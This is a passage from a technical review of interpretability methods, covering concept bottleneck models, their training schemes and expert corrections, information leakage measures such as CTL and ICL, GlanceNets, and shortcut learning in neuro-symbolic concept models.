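| Accuracy of automatic feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
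| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near-random" overstates how random these directions were, because the rule required only a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6. With completely fixed random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to around 0.6. But predicting a concept from the single best feature hardly got worse, and at one sparsity setting both versions scored 0.70. A dictionary with 73,728 features is likely to contain some that match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

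Labels remove this weakness because the designer of AlignSAE chooses the slot for "university" before training, so a good score on new questions cannot come from searching a large dictionary for a chance match. However, labels do not show that the language model itself uses the slot's direction. AlignSAE sits outside a frozen model, so by Gao and colleagues' distinction it is a tool for reading a finished network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one slots come from their training objective and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises its knowledge.

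In a harder experiment, Yang and colleagues used questions that combined two of 20 relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?". The right slot was the most active every time, at both steps, though a linear probe identified the relation nearly as well. But swaps succeeded in only 7.86 per cent of cases, compared with at most 2.7 per cent for the unlabelled autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that they changed the activity at only one position in one layer, while the model uses all the earlier positions to work out the answer. The relation evidently reaches the answer by paths that bypass the slot.

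Yang and colleagues also tried 91 relations from FB15K, a database of facts. The right slot was the most active for 98.7 per cent of training questions and 75.7 per cent of new ones. Guessing would give about 1 per cent. The two weakest relations had only four and six training entities. For this larger set, they report how well the slots identify relations, but they don't report any swaps.

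## Concept bottleneck models and the cost of predicting through named variables

AlignSAE's slots sat beside a finished network, so information could reach the answer without passing through them. A concept bottleneck model closes off such paths. One network, *g*, turns the input *x* into a list of *k* concept predictions, and a second, *f*, computes the answer from that list alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

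For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "black wings" and "hooked beak", and the answer would be the species. Researchers had built models like this for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by resizing one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. The model needs concept labels only during training, because afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

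### Three ways to train the two halves

Let L_Y measure the error in the answer and L_C the error in a concept. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

- *Independent.* Train *g* to predict the concept labels, and separately train *f* to predict the answer from the true labels. Since *f* never receives *g*'s output in training, it cannot learn to exploit anything else that output contains. This protects the meaning of the concepts inside *f*. The price is that in use, *f* has to work with imperfect predictions that it was not trained on.
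- *Sequential.* Train *g* first, then train *f* on *g*'s predictions. This protects the concept predictions, because the answer has no influence on how *g* learns, and it lets *f* adjust to *g*'s usual mistakes. But *f* may also pick up whatever else those predictions carry.
- *Joint.* Train both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c^{(i)}_j\big)\Big]$$

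The joint scheme preserves the accuracy of the answer. With λ near 0 it reduces to an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential scheme. When λ is small, training can make the "black wings" variable a less accurate indicator of black wings if that helps the network identify the species.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tried the schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-ray examples, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The bird concept labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with the majority label for each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as black-winged.

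| Training | Knees, root-mean-square error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted, with concepts as a second output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee-grading task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the unrestricted network. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, which makes the result less surprising. On the bird task, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over 6 with the other two schemes. The joint model still predicted the concepts well, getting 3.1 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, against 9.3 per cent for linear probes on an unrestricted network.

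The main attraction is that an expert can correct a concept and the model will update its answer. The researchers simulated the expert by substituting true labels. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections and better than them when all ten concepts were corrected, as expected, since its *f* was trained on true labels. On the bird task, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours together. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and because the majority votes make each "correction" describe the typical member of the species, so it gives information about the answer as well as about the bird in the picture.

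Two findings from the knee data suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to whether corrections will work. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced *f*, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer, the accuracy of concepts and answers hardly changed but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

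They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of scene in training and a different one in the test. The unrestricted network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2 per cent. Several species share each concept, so the concepts were less tied to any one background.

These figures are from 2020. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, October 2026) found that a strict bottleneck no longer lowers accuracy on the birds when the model has all 112 concepts. The strict bottleneck identified 69.6 per cent of species correctly, and an unrestricted network 68.6 per cent. Only the difference within each study is meaningful, because the unrestricted network in 2020 reached 82.5 per cent. The bottleneck still lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is too short.

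### When the list leaves something out

Suppose a concept list contains "black wings" and "black beak" but nothing about size. Crows and ravens both have the values (1, 1), so *f* receives the same input for both and has to give the same answer. If the two species are equally common, *f* will be wrong on half of these birds, however well *g* predicts the concepts. An unrestricted network could tell many of them apart by size.

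A concept list is complete if the input adds nothing about the answer once the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this as

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

If the photographs always show whether a bird is a crow or a raven, this quantity is one bit in the example. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can name every relevant concept in advance.

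To measure the loss in accuracy, Marcou and colleagues deleted concepts from the bird data and from a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. Their strict bottleneck passes only yes-or-no values to *f*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
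| Strict bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

A linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts still gets about a quarter of the answers wrong, so the list lacks information. For the birds, the true values of 22 concepts are enough to identify 84.9 per cent of them, but the bottleneck identifies only 47.9 per cent, so most of its errors must come from mistakes in the predicted concepts. In a list of 112 concepts, many overlap, so the others can often make up for one wrong value. The short list has probably lost this redundancy.

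Bottlenecks that pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values can reduce the loss of accuracy, but in a way that undermines the names. If *g* gives "black wings" a probability of 0.95 for ravens and 0.90 for crows, *f* can separate the species by a difference that has nothing to do with wings. This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga found that training schemes that limit such extra information, like the independent one, lost the most accuracy as the list of bird concepts shrank. A jointly trained model that stays accurate with a short list may therefore be relying on leakage.

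A complete list of concepts can also fail if *f* is too simple. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. The concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gets all four combinations right. A more flexible *f* fixes this but makes the final step harder for a person to follow.

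When the problem is that the concept list is too short, the direct remedy is to add concepts. But as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concepts Worth Having*, expert labels are scarce, and labels from vision-language models tend to be less accurate. The two usual alternatives keep the short list but let more information through the bottleneck.

### Giving each concept a vector

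Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace each concept's single number with a vector. From the picture, the network computes two vectors for concept *i*, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. It also computes the probability p̂_i that the concept is present, and uses it to mix the two vectors into one, v_i:

$$v_i = v_i^{\text{absent}} + \hat p_i\left(v_i^{\text{present}} - v_i^{\text{absent}}\right)$$

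If the network gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows the wings are white, the expert sets the probability to 1, and *f* receives the "present" vector instead of a mixture that was nine-tenths "absent". During training, the method makes such corrections to concepts chosen at random (a quarter of them in the experiments) so that *f* learns to respond to them.

The embedding model recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts and 256 possible answers, it beat a network trained without concepts by about 5 percentage points. In the 2026 comparison, its accuracy was 64.8 per cent with 22 bird concepts and 91.9 per cent with nine animal concepts, equal or close to that of the unrestricted network.

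Unlike a strict bottleneck, a concept embedding model does not guarantee the same answer for two pictures with the same concept values, because its vectors also depend on the picture. Two birds can both have "white wings" with probability 1 and still send different vectors to *f*. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the "white wings" vectors formed one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without, and that birds of the same species lay close together inside each cluster. The vector therefore carries information about the species as well as whether the bird has white wings.

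Researchers disagree about whether this design still counts as a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that all the information flows through concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole vector. Gao and colleagues agree that the design preserves the bottleneck's attribution to distinct concepts, but Debot and Marra classify the vectors as an unnamed channel. Debot and Marra's view seems right for anyone who reads only the probabilities, since those probabilities no longer determine the answer.

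The evidence on corrections fits this reading. Embedding models tolerate a few wrong corrections better than plain bottlenecks do, and their designers suggest that even the wrong vector holds useful information about the answer. That helps when experts make mistakes, but it also means that changing a concept changes the answer less. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that, on the birds, supplying the true concepts improved an embedding model less than it improved a plain bottleneck. On the celebrity photographs, however, the embedding model ended up more accurate than plain bottlenecks after many corrections.

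### Letting information go around the concepts

The other remedy adds variables *z*, which have no names or concept labels, and computes the answer from the predicted concepts and *z* together, as ŷ = f(ĉ, *z*). *z* is known as a side channel or a residual. Adding it restores accuracy for any concept list because, in the extreme case, *z* alone can determine the answer.

An unnamed channel *z* removes a strict bottleneck's guarantee that the answer depends only on the named variables. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model with such a channel does not allow clean corrections, because *z* may already contain information about the concept an expert is changing. If *z* also reflects wing colour, an expert who changes "black wings" to "white wings" gives the predictor *f* contradictory evidence, and *f* may rely on *z*. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections had little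 effect on the accuracy of models with an unnamed channel.

One can measure how much a model relies on the channel by switching it off. Debot and Marra replace *z* with values that do not depend on the picture, for example by averaging the predictions over values of *z* from the training set. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_x = \bar y_x\,\right]$$

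where y_x is the usual answer and ȳ_x the answer with the channel off. By the bound they use, a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 test pictures is accurate to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. (Their paper gives 2 points, which seems to be a slip.)

Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy scored low, even on an addition task where the concepts determined the answer and *f* was flexible enough to compute it. So a network may use the channel just because it is available. Penalising the difference between the two sets of predictions made the models rely more on the concepts and respond better to corrections. In one case, accuracy at judging whether a celebrity looks young fell only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent, while the largest weights moved from unnamed variables to concepts such as grey hair. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses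 a cruder method, which drops the whole channel at random during training.

Marcou and colleagues let a correction change the channel too. Their model treats the concept scores and the channel's variables as jointly normal, with a covariance that it estimates for each picture. For one concept and one channel variable, correcting the concept's score from μ_c to a new value moves the channel's mean to

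$$\mu_r + \frac{\Sigma_{rc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\left(z_c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c\right)$$

If a concept's score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a channel variable, raising the score by 4 raises the channel variable by 2. The training objective also includes the error in the answer after all the concepts are corrected. With 20 channel variables and 22 bird concepts, the model identified 68.2 per cent of species correctly without corrections and over 90 per cent with every concept corrected. A linear classifier gets 84.9 per cent from the true concepts alone, so the model must be combining information from the concepts and the channel variables.

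The extra term in the objective mattered most when the channel was large. Without it, a model with 500 channel variables hardly improved, no matter how many concepts the researchers corrected. Adding the term made the model respond to corrections about as well as one with 20 channel variables.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

In practice, an expert will check only a few concepts. Suppose a model's severity score adds its estimates for bone spurs and joint narrowing, and one estimate is 0.3 too high while the other is 0.3 too low. The errors cancel, so an expert who corrects only the bone spurs makes the score wrong by 0.3. In a strict bottleneck, correcting joint narrowing as well removes the error. If the model also has an unnamed channel *z*, the compensating error may be in *z*, where nobody can correct it.

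Espinosa Zarlenga had argued that extra information is benign under two conditions: the model keeps all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own variable. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which he co-authored, prove that this is not enough. They construct cases that satisfy the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, but in which correcting the concepts increases the expected squared error by any chosen amount. These are worst cases, and the theorem does not imply that they are common. In their experiments, however, incomplete concept lists were associated with more harm from corrections, and training on the fully corrected case did not reliably prevent harm when only some concepts were corrected.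 Penalizing every increase in error as more concepts were corrected made such harm much rarer and smaller.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends first on how complete the list of concepts is. One can estimate this by training a classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* does, and comparing its accuracy with that of an unrestricted network. The classifier should be flexible, because one that is too simple can score badly even when the list is complete. This test is not sufficient, because the list of 22 bird concepts would pass it easily, with 84.9 per cent for the classifier against 64.8 for the unrestricted network, yet the strict bottleneck built on that list did badly. So one should also train *f* on predicted concepts and check the accuracy again.

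If the concept list passes both tests, a strict bottleneck that sends yes-or-no values to the final predictor is the obvious choice, because the alternatives would recover little accuracy. Independent training suits cases where experts will correct many concepts, and sequential training suits cases where they will correct few.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, the choice of model depends on what people need the names for. Someone who has to justify each decision from the named concepts should keep the strict bottleneck and either extend the list or accept the errors. If the concept values are yes-or-no and *f* is simple, a person can still work out exactly how the model got from the concepts to its answer, even a wrong one. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list, and when the model is wrong, such a list cannot explain why a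 different answer would have been correct.

If accuracy matters more and experts will still make corrections, the choice is between embeddings and a small channel trained to respond to corrections. Marcou and colleagues found that their channel did better on the short bird list when experts corrected only a few concepts, while embeddings did slightly better when experts corrected all of them. This evidence comes from a single study by the channel's designers. A separate channel also has a practical advantage, since its designer can limit its size and switch it off.

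If nobody will correct the predicted concepts, an unrestricted network that also predicts the concepts may be enough. This kind of network had the lowest error in the 2020 bird experiment, but it doesn't use its concept predictions to produce its answer, so they cannot explain that answer.

Tests of any design that allows corrections should imitate their real use by correcting one concept at a time, in the order experts would check them. They should also count how often a correction makes the answer worse.

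## When a named variable carries more than its name, or something else

A named variable can predict its concept with perfect accuracy and still mislead. Accuracy depends only on whether the variable's score falls above or below a threshold, but the rest of the network receives the score itself.

### How leakage works

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to decide whether a photograph shows a bird, and its only concept is "has wings", where a score above 0.5 counts as "yes". Half the animals have wings, and of those, half are birds and half are insects. If the score conveyed only whether an animal has wings, the model would have to guess which winged animals are birds.

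Joint training, which adjusts both halves of the model at once, can get around this. The network can give birds a wings score of 0.9, winged insects 0.6 and all other animals 0.1. Every concept prediction is correct, but the final predictor *f* can output "bird" whenever the score exceeds 0.75. The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 encodes a second property, such as feathers, which is not on the list. If an expert confirms that a winged insect has wings and sets its score to 1.0, this erases the second property, and *f* classifies the insect as a bird. If the expert does this for every winged animal, accuracy on them falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

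Leakage can lower the total training loss. The usual loss for a concept is minus the logarithm of the probability given to its true value. For the winged animals, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give an average concept loss of 0.31, while guessing between birds and insects gives a label loss of 0.69. If the concept loss has weight λ, leakage lowers the total loss when 0.31λ is less than 0.69, which is true for any λ below about 2.2. With scores of 0.99 and 0.95, the concept loss is only 0.03, and leakage lowers the total loss up to a λ of about 22, provided that *f* can distinguish such close scores. A larger λ therefore brings the scores closer together but does not necessarily make them equal.

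Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. If that happens and a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

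They distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a variable holds more information about the answer than its concept does, as in the bird example. In interconcept leakage, a variable holds extra information about other concepts, which can help the model make up for its mistakes.

### Leakage without joint training

A concept predictor's scores can carry more information than the named concepts, even when the predictor is trained first, without the task's answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every picture, and using those values alone could not give better than 50 per cent accuracy. A network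 trained on the predicted scores got 69 per cent right.

The scores are informative because each one depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two digits can both be clearly not a 4 and still lie at different distances from that boundary. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the pictures, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the data onto a few directions, which preserves some of the data's structure.

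Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless concepts they defined with random boundaries, and the effect grew with the number of concepts. A score's usefulness is therefore weak evidence that its concept matters. For example, a predicted "increase in tremors" may help a model diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are only weakly related in the data.

Leakage is worse when a needed concept is missing. In another of their tests, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. Predicting from the true labels for the two concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two named variables predicted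 the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled variable for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because that variable did not reliably learn the concept and the named ones still carried information about each other.

### One concept doing the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee X-ray task by training bottlenecks that each used only one of the ten concepts. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade, with the range across the ten choices of concept.

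| Input to the final predictor | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Predicted concepts, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predicted concepts, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model with any one of the ten concepts predicted the grade nearly as well as a model with all ten, so most of the information about the grade must have come from something other than the named concept. Sequential training had a lower error than the true labels for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the two similar, but the difference fits the milder leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found.

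Margeloiu and colleagues also examined the concept predictors with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This also happened when the concept predictors were trained independently of the final answer, so pressure to improve that answer cannot be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models can make predictions about a part of a bird, such as its bill, without visual information from that part. One likely reason is that all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so any mark of the species also predicted its leg colour. The maps are not conclusive, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable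 for bottlenecks.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues show that accuracy is weak evidence of what a model's concept scores represent. They trained two bottleneck models on rendered pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model still got every answer right, while the other's accuracy fell to about a third.

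Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares the information that a predicted concept ĉ_i gives about the answer *y* with the information that the true concept c_i gives:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the bird example, a quarter of the photographs show birds, so the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether an animal has wings supplies 0.31 of those bits, and the leaky score supplies all 0.81. The CTL is therefore (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62.

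The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Let R(*a*, *b*) be the information that two variables share, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. Then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

Subtracting the figure for the true concepts matters because real concepts are often related. For example, black wings and black tails may occur together, and a model that reproduces this relation is not leaking.

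Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had earlier proposed two impurity scores. For the oracle impurity score, they train a small network for every pair of concepts to predict one from the variable for the other, then compare the results with predictions made from the other concept's true labels. The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread over several other variables.

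| Measure | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | Extra information about the answer | Can be near zero because the model ignores its concepts |
| ICL | Extra information shared by two named variables | Does not measure information about the answer |
| Oracle impurity | Information about other listed concepts | Well above zero even for models that pass on only yes or no; varies between runs |
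| Niche impurity | Information spread over several variables | High even for models that pass on only yes or no |
| Accuracy after correcting every concept | Whether *f* relies on more than the true values | Can miss leakage; expensive with many concepts |

On eight data sets, Parisini and colleagues measured how each score correlated with the accuracy that models lost when every concept was correct. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and −0.06 to 0.82 for oracle impurity.

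They also write that a bad response to corrections always means leakage. That seems too strong if an expert corrects only some of the concepts, because the remaining errors may no longer cancel out.

When a model has a low leakage score, we also need to check whether it predicts the answer from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000 for a design called ECBM, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a plain bottleneck. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so we can't tell from its clean concept variables how it reached the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a bypass as another route for leakage.

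Extra information is harder to measure in concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector. The bias in estimates of mutual information depends on the number of dimensions, so one cannot simply subtract the estimate for a yes-or-no label from the estimate for a vector. Corrections are not a reliable test of these models either. Because training includes random corrections, the network can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever of a concept's two vectors a correct expert would choose. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of five data sets. When it occurs, corrections improve the answers partly because they select the vector with more information about the answer, not only because they fix the concept.

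Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another information-theoretic measure. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, and its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to pass only hard values, yes or no, to the rest of the model. If a hard value is always correct, it holds exactly the information in the concept. Any leakage must therefore appear as wrong concept values, which an ordinary accuracy check can detect. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, models with independently trained halves and hard values had CTL and ICL scores close to zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard values as an ad hoc limit on information.

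Hard values reduce accuracy when the concept list is short, as with the 22 bird concepts. They also do not limit how much information a long list can carry. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

Independent training keeps the scores, but *f* never learns to exploit the differences between them. Margeloiu and colleagues think it may be the only one of the three training schemes that works as intended. It performed slightly worse than joint training on the knee task, and its accuracy was about four percentage points lower on the bird task.

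People who keep joint training can reduce leakage by raising λ. Parisini and colleagues found that this lowered leakage scores but never to zero, and that at a λ of about 10 or more the models sometimes failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Models also leaked more when their concept lists were incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons) or when their *f* was too simple for the task (in 7 of 9).

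Removing correlations between variables does not guarantee that each one carries only its own concept, because two variables can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. Mahinpei and colleagues tried concept whitening on digits with the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3", and could still predict any of the three from any part of the representation they tested.

### GlanceNets

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, treat leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. In their version of the digit test, the concept predictor trains only on 4s and 5s, and a linear classifier then uses the predictor's two variables to sort all the other digits into odd and even. They measure leakage as twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50 per cent. An ordinary bottleneck had 28 per cent leakage, meaning the classifier was about 64 per cent accurate.

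A GlanceNet is a VAE with named and unnamed latent variables. A label loss ties the named variables to their concepts. The classifier uses only these, and the unnamed variables only help to reconstruct the picture. The prior gives each class its own cluster of codes. After training, the designers set a maximum distance from a cluster's centre and a maximum reconstruction error, chosen so that together they should admit about 95 per cent of the training examples. The network rejects any input whose code is too far from every centre or whose reconstruction error is too high. A GlanceNet trained on 4s and 5s rejected a 3 because its code was far from both centres, and an 8 because the network could not reconstruct it well.

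The GlanceNet rejected about 85 per cent of the test digits, and leakage fell to about 2 per cent. Without the rejection step, leakage was around 30 per cent, so the variables themselves leaked no less than a bottleneck's. The low figure comes from the rejections, which the test counts as random guesses. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is sensible, but it would not help in the bird example, where training includes both birds and winged insects.

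GlanceNets had better alignment than bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons on three data sets, with similar accuracy. Marconato and colleagues later named two drawbacks. The method aligns variables with the factors that generate the data, which may differ from a person's own concepts, and it needs a moderate number of concept labels.

### Shortcuts

In the bird example, the "has wings" variable did indicate whether an animal had wings. In a shortcut, a variable has the wrong meaning altogether, but the final answers are still right. This can happen when training relies on the answers and has few or no concept labels. A driving system with a built-in rule to stop for pedestrians and red lights might confuse pedestrians with red lights, because it stops for both.

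Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study the problem with a model that predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The same digit reader interprets each image separately, and a rule combines the two readings. The digits are the concepts, and the training data has no labels for them.

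Suppose first that the rule is fixed and correct, and that only 0 and 1 occur. A reader that swaps them gets every answer right: 0 + 0 becomes 1 + 1, which is still even, and 0 + 1 becomes 1 + 0, which is still odd. With the digits 0, 1 and 2, there are 27 possible readers. A reader gives correct answers for all pairs only if it keeps every digit's parity (odd or even) or flips every digit's parity. Six readers do so:

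| Reader | 0 read as | 1 read as | 2 read as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Swaps 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads both even digits as 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads both even digits as 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flips parity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips parity | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Five of the six readers are wrong. With all ten digits, 5¹⁰ readers preserve every digit's parity and another 5¹⁰ flip it, so more than 19.5 million wrong readers fit the answers perfectly.

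The problem grows if the model also learns the rule. With three digits, the rule is a table of nine answers, one for each pair of readings. A reader can now merge 0 and 2 under any one symbol and use another for 1, which it can do in six ways. The model then uses only four entries of the table. The other five can hold either answer, so there are 6 × 2⁵ = 192 wrong combinations of reader and rule. With the digits 0 to 3, the same reasoning gives 31 wrong readers for a fixed rule and 55,296 wrong combinations for a learned one. Bortolotti and colleagues publish counts about twice as large, 63 and roughly 111,000, but the increase is similar. These totals exclude readers that only rename the digits consistently, which a few labels can correct.

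### When labels or constraints rule shortcuts out

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if the count of wrong combinations is zero, any model that fits the answers as well as possible has the right concepts and the right rule, up to renaming. The theorem assumes that the picture determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the learned rule never becomes more confident by mixing two concept values that lead to different answers.

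A more informative answer can reduce the count to zero. If the model must output the sum itself and the rule is fixed, two pictures of the digit *d* must add up to 2*d*, so the reader has to classify each one as *d*. The table compares F1 scores on the two tasks for three models without concept labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Rule | Sum task, digits | Parity task, answers | Parity task, digits |
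|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck | Learned | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

On the parity task, the models tended to merge several digits into one, which is the simplest way to get the answers right. Giving DeepProbLog the correct rule helped only partly.

Concept labels rule out wrong readers, but how many labels are needed depends on the task. With a fixed parity rule and only the digits 0, 1 and 2, labels for 0 and 2 are enough, because the reader must map 1 to an odd digit and 1 is the only one. With all ten digits, the reader could mistake any unlabelled digit for another of the same parity, so every digit needs labels.

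When a model also learns the rule, it can learn the correct concepts and still get the rule wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues excluded from training every pair with an even first digit and an odd second digit. A model can then read each digit as 0 if even and 1 if odd, and subtract the second from the first. This works for the training pairs but gives −1 for the missing ones. They tested a bottleneck with two kinds of supervision: digit labels, and rule examples, which give *f* the true digits and the right answer.

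| Supervision | Answers on familiar kinds of pair | Answers on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digit labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with both, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when *f* received the true digits directly.

Other constraints can help. A model that shares its concepts across several tasks has to learn meanings that work for all of them, though enough suitable tasks may be hard to find. All of these experiments already read each object separately, which prevents the model from mixing the objects' concepts. Contrastive learning, which trains the reader to treat altered copies of a picture alike, stopped the model from merging digits but did not make the readings more accurate. Rewarding the model for reconstructing the picture or for using all the concept values evenly did not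 improve accuracy either.

### Telling leakage from shortcuts

The diagnosis needs a test sample with correct concept labels. It should include combinations of concepts that are missing from the training data.

1. Compare each variable's values with the true concept in a table. If the answers are right but the concepts are wrong in a regular way, such as every 2 read as a 0, suspect a shortcut. Scattered errors suggest that the model learned the concept badly.
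2. Shuffle the concept values between inputs. If the answers hardly change, the model is not using its concepts, and low leakage scores mean little.
3. Round every score to yes or no, leave its mistakes in place, and retrain *f* on the rounded values. If accuracy falls clearly, the scores carried useful information beyond yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues use this difference between soft and hard values as a measure of leakage.
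4. Train a flexible classifier on the true concept labels alone. If the full model beats it, the model is getting information from somewhere other than the concepts.
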